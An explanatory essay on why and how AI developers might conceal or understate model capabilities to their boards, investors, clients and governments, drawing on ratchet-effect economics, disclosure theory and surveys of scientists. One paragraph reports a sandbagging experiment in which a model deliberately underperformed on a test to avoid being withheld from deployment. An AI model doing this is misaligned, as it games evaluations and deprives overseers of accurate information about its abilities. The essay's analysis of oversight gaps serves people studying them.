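# When AI developers conceal or understate capabilities to their own sponsors

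## Who are an AI developer's sponsors, and what counts as concealing a capability from them?

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. This work requires a great deal of outside money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The people who provide this money, and those who supervise how a developer spends it, need to know what its models can do. They rarely test the models themselves and mostly depend on what the developer tells them.

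A *sponsor* is anyone who funds, buys or formally supervises a developer's work. Sponsors include boards, investors, commercial partners, grant funders and government clients, and each makes different decisions based on what the developer tells it.

### What each sponsor supplies and decides

A board of directors supplies authority. It appoints the chief executive and can approve or stop large decisions, including the release of a model. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an arrangement in which company leadership briefs a board committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the developer has dealt with its safety concerns. The committee also receives regular technical assessments of current and future models and meets staff from the safety teams, so leadership is not its only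 source, though this information all comes from inside the company.

Investors supply money and decide whether to supply more, and at what price. The authority they get in return varies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a structure that largely separates control from investment. Buyers of ordinary shares will get one vote per share, but an entity belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, though on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees acting together can overrule it. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. Two of the people who would report a new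 capability to Anthropic's board therefore sit on it, so asking what the board knew means asking what the other directors knew.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns would-be shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also states on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

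Commercial partners supply computing power, customers or cash in return for access to the technology. Sometimes the terms of the deal depend on a capability. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI able to match people across most kinds of work. It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under an earlier definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion in total, according to documents that Willison, a software developer, cites in a history of the clause. Until the clause ended, a claim about a model's abilities could affect what the two companies owed each other.

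Grant funders pay for research, mostly at universities and non-profit laboratories, and decide whether to renew the grants. They play a small part in frontier AI but a large one in fields such as virology.

Government clients supply contracts and decide which models to buy and which tasks to trust them with. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to prototype frontier AI for national security, which made the Pentagon its funder as well as its customer.

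### Regulators, and governments with several roles

A regulator also supervises developers, but it is not a sponsor, because its authority comes from law and covers every firm that fits the legal definition, whether or not the firm asked it for anything. It often needs the same facts as a developer's board, so a report that misleads the board may also mislead a regulator that relies on the same test results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a developer has used a model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither text specifies which facts about internal use a developer must hand over. By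 contrast, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that pharmaceutical companies must give the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing, well before a drug reaches the market.

One government can hold several of these roles at the same time. In June 2026 the US government was a tester, a regulator and a dissatisfied client of Anthropic. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies can test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a demonstration that users could get around the models' safeguards. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a paper from a think tank that supports the administration,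 describes both steps and reports that Commerce relaxed the controls by the end of the month. Meanwhile, the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a clash over their military use, Fortune (2026) reported. The government may also become a shareholder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea of leading AI companies giving US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* story that Moon (2026) summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

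These roles carry different rights to information. A contract may entitle a client to test results, while a voluntary scheme only invites the developer to share them. When a developer does not tell the government about a capability, it matters which office asked and what legal authority it had.

Auditors and other third-party evaluators, who test a developer's models or examine its records, are not sponsors either. The developer usually hires them, and they pass information to the people who do have authority. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising to work with an external auditor and to set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December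 and to aim for a first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### Capability results and undisclosed models

A *capability result* is evidence of what a system can do, from a test, an experiment or actual use. (For the physicists, biologists and weapons makers who face the same problem, the "system" may be a bomb, a virus or a missile.)

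Developers get most of their results from structured tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares a model's scores on standard problem sets with other models' scores. A bottleneck assessment focuses on the hard steps that would hold back someone trying to do harm. In a threat simulation, testers build a realistic scenario, such as an attack on a company's network, and see how far the model gets.

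All of these depend on *elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance in a test. A model that fails a hacking task with one attempt and no tools may pass it with twenty attempts, a command line and better instructions. Both results are honest, but only the second gives much evidence of what a determined user could do, and even careful testing has limits.

Test results can change which safeguards a developer applies to a model. METR, a non-profit that itself tests frontier models, compares company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In most of them, the developer checks test results against a list of dangerous capability levels, and a model that reaches one of them needs stronger safeguards. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices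 develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Capability results also include more than test scores. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how the models they use in-house relate to their public ones, what share of internal computing goes to the in-house models, and in which areas, such as cyberattack, those models' abilities have jumped. A developer could report every benchmark score correctly and still leave a sponsor unaware of such a jump.

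Normally, only the developer has such evidence for a time. An *undisclosed model* is a trained model that the developer's staff use but that has not been announced to outsiders. The America First Policy Institute calls such models universal in the industry and estimates that they were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026. The reasons for the delay are mostly mundane. After training, engineers still have to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it affordable to run for many users, and improve its performance on important tasks. Outsiders may also have to wait after a model is announced. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

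In the meantime, staff use the new model, mainly to write code and do AI research, so a developer has a reason to adopt it long before it is fit to sell. Outsiders see little of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. But a model can be undisclosed to the public without being concealed from the board, which may have been fully briefed on it.

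### Four forms of concealment

Suppose an AI laboratory's new, still undisclosed model passes a hacking test by breaking into a replica of a company's network and taking control of it without human help, which the previous model never did. Three weeks later, the laboratory's board will meet to decide whether to release the model. Management has four ways to keep the board from learning about this capability.

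| Form | Definition | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Having a capability result and not passing it to the sponsor | Leaves the test out of the board papers and never raises it |
| Understating | Reporting a capability as weaker, less certain or further off than the developer believes | Writes that the model "can assist with parts of simple attacks", though its testers believe it can take over a network alone |
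| Late reporting | Passing on a result only after the sponsor's decision or deadline that it bore on | Sends the board the full result a week after the vote |
| Not looking | Leaving a test undone, or doing it weakly, so that there is no result to report | Postpones the test until after the meeting, or allows the model one attempt without tools and records a failure |

A laboratory can also conceal a capability by not looking for it, setting up its tests so that nobody sees the model pass one it could have passed. This form of concealment is the hardest to tell from ordinary work, because no laboratory has time to run every test as thoroughly as possible. Management's report to the board can help distinguish the two. Directors who read "we ran this once, without tools, and would not rely on it" can ask for a better test, while directors who read "the model failed our hacking test" will probably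 stop worrying.

Whether a developer understated a capability depends on what it believed at the time, even if that belief was wrong. Suppose the testers sincerely think the pass was a fluke and the board paper reflects that. If the model later turns out to hack networks with ease, the paper was mistaken, but the developer did not understate the capability in this sense.

Delay alone does not make a report late. Three weeks is enough time to add a page to the board papers, but three hours might not be. A similar dispute arose when Anthropic filed its prospectus 26 days after the end of the third quarter without full results for that quarter. Some critics called this hiding. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that 26 days was too short to prepare accounts to the required standard and that the figures would probably arrive in the next amendment, along with the share price. If so, the reporting would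 not be late, because investors would have the figures before they had to decide.

### What falls outside the subject

Keeping a capability secret from the public or from rivals is different from concealing it from sponsors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish only high-level summaries about their internal models and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. A laboratory that did this and also briefed its board would withhold much from the public without concealing anything from its sponsors.

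The opposite error, overstating what a system can do, is more familiar because sponsors tend to fund work that looks promising. The same company can make both errors. For example, our invented laboratory might boast to investors about the model's programming ability while playing down the hacking result to its board.

A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that they would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its visible reasoning that it needed to underperform. A developer that believes such a score passes on the error in good faith, but one that recognizes the sandbagging and reports the low score anyway is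 understating the model's capability.

### Three questions for every case

The first is whether the developer knew. A tester may have seen the hacking result when the executive who briefed the board had not. In that case the company had the result and the board did not get it, but the executive did not lie. A developer knowingly understates a capability if it believes the capability is greater than it reports, and evidence of that belief usually has to come from emails, notes or testimony. If the developer did not look for the capability, there is no result to know about, so the question is whether it had good reason to expect one.

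The second question is whether the developer had a duty to tell the sponsor. A duty can come from a law, a contract, a company's own rules, or a direct question from someone entitled to an answer. If the board in the invented example has a standing rule that it must see every test of this kind, a developer that stays silent breaks the rule. A small shareholder with no right to internal test results isn't owed the same disclosure, nor is a government agency whose testing scheme is voluntary. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", which is weaker than a statute. When the developer has no duty to tell, its silence may still leave a sponsor badly informed, but that is a gap in the rules, and calling it deception would blame the developer for something the rules allowed.

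The third is whether the sponsor's decision depended on the result. The hacking test clearly matters to a vote on releasing the model, but would hardly matter to a vote on a new office lease. Some cases in between are harder, such as a board so keen on the launch that it would have voted yes even if it had seen the result. In that case the developer still withheld something relevant, but nobody can show that the outcome would have been different.

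## Why would a developer understate what it has built?

Developers usually have more to gain by exaggerating. Investors will pay more for a share of an AI laboratory with stronger models, and a government client will prefer the supplier whose system seems to do more. Frontier developers also depend heavily on outside money, and they lose much of it if sponsors underestimate their models.

A developer has a reason to understate what it has built only if it expects a good result to worsen its position. It can have that reason even while trying to impress someone else.

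### What makes a good result unwelcome

A sponsor may respond to a good result by raising its demands. A client that sees a system finish a job in half the agreed time may want the next job at half the price. Similarly, a subordinate who will earn a bonus for beating a target has a reason to argue for a low one. Jensen (2003) argues that companies cause this gaming when they pay people for their performance against a budget or target. Superiors and subordinates then both lie when drawing up the budget, and the company loses the unbiased information it needs to coordinate its work.

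A developer may also understate a model's capabilities to keep it below a threshold in a safety policy, because the stronger safeguards required above that level take time and money to build. Suppose a policy requires them once a model completes seven out of ten hacking tasks. A developer whose model completes seven or eight could lower the score below seven by allowing fewer attempts at each task, and might release the model weeks earlier. Developers can also benefit from crossing a threshold. While the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that its systems were more capable.

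Developers may also fear losing control of the work. A sponsor that learns how much a project can do might classify it, hand it to another team, or stop it. Governments have the widest powers to do this, as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. Money does not easily make up for losing control, so a researcher who cares about directing the work might hide a success even from a generous funder.

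### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied rising targets most closely, starting with factories in planned economies. A central planner typically bases a factory's next target partly on its last output, a practice that Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A manager who beats the target earns a reward now but a harder target later. The *ratchet effect* is the resulting incentive to hide what one can do.

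Factory workers on piece rates, who are paid a set amount per item, understood this long before economists modelled it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a 1931 account of a tyre plant where workers in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day. The company immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that $7 was the most they could earn and deliberately kept their output to that level, though they could have produced more.

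An example shows how strong the incentive can be. A factory works for three periods, and its bonus in each is its output minus its target. The first target is 60, and each later target is the previous period's output. The factory can produce 60 without strain or 100 with extra effort, which costs it 12 each time.

| Plan | Output in each period | Bonus in each period | Total cost of effort | What the factory keeps |
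|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full output throughout | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 0, 0 | 36 | 4 |
| Hold back until the last period | 60, 60, 100 | 0, 0, 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Full output, with the target fixed at 60 | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 40, 40 | 36 | 84 |

Under the moving target, holding back earns the factory seven times as much as working at full capacity. Each output before the last is added to one bonus and then subtracted from the next as the new target, so the three bonuses always add up to the last output minus 60. Effort in the first two periods therefore costs money without raising the total.

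This assumes that the planner deducts money when output falls below target. If the bonus can't go below zero, the factory does better still, earning 56, by delivering 100, dropping to 60 to lower the target, and then delivering 100 again. The planner gets 220 units in the first case and 260 in the second, when it could have had 300.

To remedy this, the planner could promise to keep the target at 60, as in the last row of the table, but would have a reason to break that promise. Once the factory has delivered 100, the planner knows what it can produce and could save up to 80 in bonuses over the next two periods by raising the target. A manager who expects this will hold back despite the promise.

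*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models this problem. The planner knows less than the firm about what the firm can produce, revises the incentive scheme as it learns, and cannot commit in advance to how it will do so. Firms respond by underproducing. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a two-period version in which each period has its own short-term contract and the firm may quit rather than accept the second. In models like these, able firms or workers usually copy the output of less able ones, which is called *pooling*, so the sponsor cannot tell them apart.

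How much anyone holds back depends on how much the future matters to them. The manager of a factory about to close has no reason to worry about next year's target, and in the example even the most calculating manager works at full capacity in the final period.

### Do people hold back in practice?

People who understate their abilities are hard to catch in a real workplace, because an observer would have to know what they could have produced. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers set each player's ability.

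Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran their experiment in China, where many managers had dealt with real planners. *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) describes 10 sessions with students and 12 with managers from the textile industry. Some participants played firms with high or low productivity and chose an output, while others played planners, who saw the output and assigned an easy or a tough contract. Everyone played 36 games and switched roles after every six. The stakes were high for the managers and some of the students. The expected payoff was 150 yuan a game if both types of firm chose the same output, the middle of the three at which such pooling could be stable. An associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month at the time.

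At first most firms ignored the planner's likely response and chose the output that suited their productivity. High-productivity firms learned to hold back output with experience, but a sizeable share still weren't doing so in the last 12 games. Multiplying the students' pay by five made them act strategically sooner, but by the end the higher pay made no difference. Managers held back more when the instructions referred to planners and firms than when they used neutral terms, while the wording hardly affected students. People who had met the problem at work seem to have recognised it when the instructions used familiar words.

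Charness and colleagues simplified the game further. In their experiment, with 159 participants in France, a firm rented a food stand to a worker. The worker kept the proceeds, so the firm's only income was the rent. A third of the workers had high talent and could afford to pay more, but the firm did not know which ones. The rent for the first week was 15. The firm then saw how much the worker had produced and chose a rent of either 30 or 66 for the next two weeks.

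A talented worker who produced as much as possible in the first week earned 35, then 34 more if the firm charged the higher rent, for a total of 69. One who held back earned 22.5 at first, then 70 more if the firm charged the lower rent, for a total of 92.5.

In practice rounds that ended after one week, talented workers chose high output 65 times out of 70. When a second stage followed, they chose it only 106 times out of 280, or 38%. Holding back was the better choice on average, worth about 88 compared with 72 for revealing one's talent, because firms charged the higher rent after 92% of high outputs and only 12% of low ones. Of the 14 talented workers, nine rarely revealed their ability in the first stage, four always did, and one chose almost at random.

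Competition nearly removed the effect. When two firms bid for each worker, talented workers chose high output in all 180 cases, because a worker facing a high rent could go to the other firm. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers chose high output in 145 of 164 cases (88%). Firms in that version did charge more after high output, but a worker who held back might not be there in the second stage to benefit from the lower rent.

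Participants made these choices by clicking on an output level, which is very different from doing a job badly on purpose. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, therefore had participants do an actual task for two periods at a piece rate. People held back in the first period when high individual output would lower their rate in the second. They hardly did so when the rate depended on their group's total output, since each could work at full speed and hope the others would slow down. When group members could talk beforehand, they held back again. Holding back also left workers less productive later, probably because they had practised less.

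There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted fewer trees during a trial period if low productivity could earn them a higher rate afterwards. An earlier laboratory study found little sign of the effect, but the players who set the quotas seldom raised them after a good result, so the other players had little reason to hold back. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020), a study of senior managers, shows that tests common in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. The experiments establish that many people will hide ability when they benefit from doing so and have had time to see why, but they give no basis for estimating how often executives do this.

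### Why silence can give a developer away

A factory in these models hides its ability by producing less. An AI developer doesn't have to give up as much. It can build the better system, use it, and leave the test result out of its report. Whether this works depends on what the sponsor infers from the missing result.

Suppose a laboratory has measured how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value was equally likely before the test. The laboratory wants the sponsor to think the model is safe. It can show the sponsor the true result or say nothing, but it can't show a false one.

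If the laboratory says nothing, the sponsor might assume average danger, 0.5. Any laboratory with a result below 0.5 would then do better to disclose it. The sponsor can work this out, so it concludes that a silent laboratory has a result between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. Now laboratories with results between 0.5 and 0.75 also want to disclose, which raises the average among those still silent to 0.875. This continues until only a laboratory with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by disclosing.

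This is *unravelling*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described in 1981 for sellers who know more than their customers about what they sell. By their reasoning, a sponsor that treats silence as bad news can learn nearly everything without any power to compel disclosure. But this works only if disclosure is free and believable, both sides agree on which results are bad, and the sponsor knows the laboratory has a result.

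### When the sponsor can't tell whether a result exists

The last of these conditions often fails. A laboratory that reports nothing about hacking may have found something alarming, or it may not have run the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the better-known theory, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

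To see how much a laboratory can hide this way, let *p* be the probability that it has a result. It discloses any result below some threshold *t* and withholds any result above it. A silent laboratory is then one of two kinds:

- With probability 1 − p it has no result, and the expected danger is 1/2.
- With probability p(1 − t) it has a result above t, and the expected danger is halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2.

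Weighting these by their probabilities gives the danger that a sceptical sponsor should infer from silence:

(1 − pt²) / (2(1 − pt))

At the threshold, the laboratory must be indifferent between showing its result and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Setting them equal and rearranging gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution that lies between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and t is two-thirds. The laboratory withholds the most dangerous third of its results, and the sponsor can't correct for this by being more suspicious, because it already assumes a danger of two-thirds whenever it hears nothing. That estimate is too high if the laboratory ran no test and too low if it is hiding a result, and the sponsor can't tell which is the case.

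| Probability that the laboratory has a result | Highest danger it will disclose | Share of results it withholds | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 17% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

The laboratory discloses all its results only when the sponsor is certain that it ran the test. Even when the sponsor is 99% sure, the laboratory can still withhold the worst eleventh of its results, which are the ones the sponsor most needs.

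Harm from disclosure has a similar effect, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose the sponsor knows that the laboratory has a result, but disclosing it would harm the laboratory as much as appearing 0.1 more dangerous, perhaps because the details could reach a competitor. A laboratory at the disclosure threshold, t, then compares t + 0.1 with the average danger of those that stay silent, (1 + t)/2. The two are equal at t = 0.8, so laboratories withhold the most dangerous fifth of results.

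### Do people read silence sceptically?

All of these calculations assume that the sponsor draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked both players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the senders who withheld more were acting on those beliefs.

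Trusting sponsors would do worse than the table suggests. Suppose p is 0.75 and the sponsor treats silence as no news, keeping its estimate at 0.5. The laboratory will then withhold every result above 0.5, which is half of them instead of a third. The average danger when the laboratory is silent is actually 0.65, so the sponsor's estimate is too low.

Receivers who learn the truth after each round can find out that silence usually meant bad news. But a board that approves a release without seeing a troubling test may never hear about the test, so it gets no chance to learn this.

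### Which assumptions fit an AI laboratory?

Developers know more than their sponsors about what their models can do, and most deal with the same sponsors repeatedly. Both are conditions for a ratchet effect. Sponsors differ in how well they can commit to future terms. An investor or commercial partner can write those terms into a contract that a court will enforce. A government can promise not to tighten its rules after seeing a strong result, but a later administration need not keep the promise. Cardella and Depew mention a similar worry in environmental policy, where a firm may hesitate to develop cleaner technology if it expects success to bring stricter regulation.

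The ratchet effect probably gives AI developers little reason to understate their models to investors. The factory in the example earned its bonus for improving on its last result, while founders and employees who own shares gain from their company's total value. If a strong model doubles that value, they keep the gain even if investors expect more next year. Their position is closer to the last row of the first table, where full output pays best.

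Competition supports the same conclusion. Several investors want shares in each leading laboratory, and several laboratories want each large customer. Charness and colleagues found that people stopped hiding their ability under both kinds of competition. A laboratory that plays down its models to a client may lose the contract to a rival. A developer cannot choose among competing boards or home governments in the same way. If competition keeps developers candid about their strengths, they should be more tempted to understate them to a board or government than to investors or customers.

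If a government tightens its rules for the whole industry according to what the best models from any company can do, one laboratory gains little by hiding its own results, because a rival's results may trigger the rules anyway. This resembles the experiment in which people worked at full speed when the researchers judged them as a group. The same experiment suggests that companies would again have a reason to hide their results if they could agree to hold back together.

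AI laboratories only partly meet the conditions for unravelling. For example, their sponsors do not agree on which results are bad. An investor may be pleased to hear that a model can take over a company's network, while the board's safety committee would be alarmed. The laboratory therefore has reason to tell the investor and keep the result from the committee, but the concealment fails if the two share what they have been told.

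A laboratory can also mislead its sponsor by reporting a true score from a test with weak elicitation. The models above exclude this possibility because they assume that a laboratory can withhold a result but cannot mislead with one it discloses. The score can reassure a sceptical sponsor who would have worried if the laboratory had said nothing. The sponsor also receives more than one result. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that firms learn several things over time, and that a manager deciding whether to disclose one of them has to consider what may turn up later. A laboratory with a troubling early score might wait, hoping that a later version of the model will score better.

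The uncertainty in Dye's model about whether a result exists fits AI much better, and it varies by sponsor. A board can require management to run a particular test before every release, which brings p close to one and makes silence easy to notice. A government agency that relies on voluntary reports often doesn't know which tests a company has run, or even which models it has trained. The company can therefore withhold more from the agency than from its board, even if both are equally suspicious.

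Finally, these theories treat the developer as a single person who knows the result and decides what to do with it. In a real lab, the testers who find a dangerous capability are usually not the executives whom the delay would hurt. The testers may want credit for the finding or worry about the consequences of hiding it, and any of them could tell the board. An executive who wants to conceal a result therefore needs either their cooperation or a way to keep them from running the test.

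## How often do researchers hold results back from those who fund or supervise them?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often AI developers conceal capabilities from their sponsors. The closest attempt is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta which concerns they could raise, what discourages them from speaking up, and how they could disclose a problem. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. The results are unlikely to give a rate, because employees choose whether to take part and need not name their company, and AIWI's listed topics do not include whether management kept a test result from a board or client.

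AI staff are also hard to survey. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Employees may hold back even from a reviewer their company has invited in. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that the whole staff can benefit from a model's release or a rise in the company's value, and that some employees will worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. Many insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's own reporting system, according to interviews described in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*.

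### What outsiders can count

Some organisations question the companies instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes a company survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release and three on internal use of models. The companies report on themselves and can decline to answer. In an earlier round, recorded in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public whistleblowing policy, xAI and Anthropic said that theirs were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. A sponsor can learn from the survey which policies exist, but a company that was hiding a result would be unlikely to disclose it there.

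The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a Stanford-based team scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their flagship models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. According to Stanford Report (2025), the 13 companies formed three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM at the top. Companies were most opaque about subjects including training data and computing power.

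The fall overstates how much companies changed. In 2025 the team revised its criteria for the first time, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains, and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the list. The new companies cannot explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might explain some of it. Cooperation may matter too. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, while the team had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

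More importantly, the Index scores disclosure to the public, not to sponsors. A company with 75 points could still leave alarming hacking test results out of its board papers. The Index also covers only flagship products, so it excludes undisclosed models, which sponsors are likely to know least about. The 60 points that the average company lacks therefore can't be used to estimate how much companies conceal from sponsors.

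### Changing results under pressure from a funder

Other fields have better data, though about slightly different behaviour. Brian Martinson and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to thousands of scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Of the 3,247 early- and mid-career researchers who replied, 15.5% said that pressure from a funder had led them to alter a study's design, methods or results. Fewer than 1.5% admitted to falsification or plagiarism, according to the GMWatch news story *Scientists admit faking results for backers* (2005).

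The survey doesn't fully support that headline, because its question combined changes to results with changes to design. A funder who insists on a larger sample is also applying pressure, so some of the 15.5% may have improved their studies.

A Norwegian team asked nearly the same question in 2018 and got a much lower figure. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* reports that 4.4% had changed a study under pressure from funders or other stakeholders in the previous three years, most of them only once. The team emailed 31,206 people, nearly the whole research community in Norway, and 23% completed the questionnaire. All of Martinson's respondents had NIH funding, while 78% of the Norwegians worked at universities or university colleges and may have depended little on outside money. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that scientists had become more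 honest since 2005.

In a survey by two British unions, at least one in ten scientists in university and government laboratories said a commercial backer had asked them to tailor their conclusions or advice, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers pressured to tailor results for sponsors* (2005). This figure covers requests, and some of the scientists presumably refused.

Nearly all of these respondents were academics, whereas AI developers are mostly companies. A Belgian survey of biomedical scientists gives some idea of whether that matters. It asked about 22 kinds of misconduct, including changing results under pressure from funders. Chemistry World's *Most academic and industrial scientists polled had either committed or witnessed unethical practices* reports that 71% of the 617 university respondents and 61% of the 100 from industry had committed or witnessed at least one.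 The two groups differed little on most specific kinds, so the survey gives no sign that working for a company makes people behave worse, or at least admit to more.

None of these surveys closely measures concealment from sponsors. A funder who presses for a change usually knows what it asked for, so when a scientist gives in, the study misleads its readers rather than the funder. The Norwegian team did ask one question about decision-makers, and found that 2.5% of researchers had failed to tell users of their work about significant limitations or uncertainties. But leaving out a limitation normally makes a result look stronger than it is, which is the opposite of understating a capability.

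### Disguising a project to keep its grant

Scientists sometimes disguise their work from people with power over its funding. In 2003, Republican members of the US Congress attacked NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour. A congressional staffer then mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The agency reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

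Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked the researchers what they had done since, interviewing 30 of them and then surveying all 162 whose grants the politicians or the list had named. Of the 82 who replied to the survey, 51% had removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of later applications, including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About a quarter went beyond changing words, with 7% reframing their studies to make them less sensitive and 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them.

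Scientists who had changed their behaviour may have been more or less likely to reply than those who hadn't. The true share who reworded an application would be 26% if none of the 80 who didn't reply had done so, and 75% if all of them had. Either way, disguising applications was common among scientists who had recently come under attack. The survey had no comparison group of scientists whom Congress had left alone, so it doesn't show how common the practice is in quieter times.

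NIH staff knew what the disguised research was about, since the agency's project officers often recommended the rewording themselves. The scientists wanted to avoid politicians and campaigners, who could search the NIH's public grant database by keyword. They were also hiding a topic rather than a result, since they had no results to report when they applied.

Still, the episode shows that a sponsor is rarely one person. An official who likes a project can help the researchers hide it from the politicians who control the official's budget. Only 34% of respondents thought the controversy had reduced their chances of NIH money, and Kempner suggests that rewording helped keep the rest confident.

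### Hiding projects from management

Company scientists answer to managers who fund and supervise their work, a relationship closer to the one between a developer and its board. Some run projects without permission, a practice called *bootlegging*. In 1982, for example, Dr Cook, a researcher at the drug company Beecham, proposed trying a new filtration system to produce a drug. His manager said no, but Cook's team worked on it secretly for a year, and the company eventually invested tens of millions of pounds in a plant that used it.

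Augsdörfer (2004), in *Path dependency in unplanned R&D*, reports on 123 interviews at 57 companies in England, France and Germany. He estimates that 5 to 10% of researchers in a corporate laboratory bootlegged, meaning they worked on projects in secret, and that they spent 5 to 10% of their working hours on it. He chose the companies arbitrarily and warns that his tables have no true statistical value. People exaggerated their bootlegging more often than they played it down, because they liked to show off.

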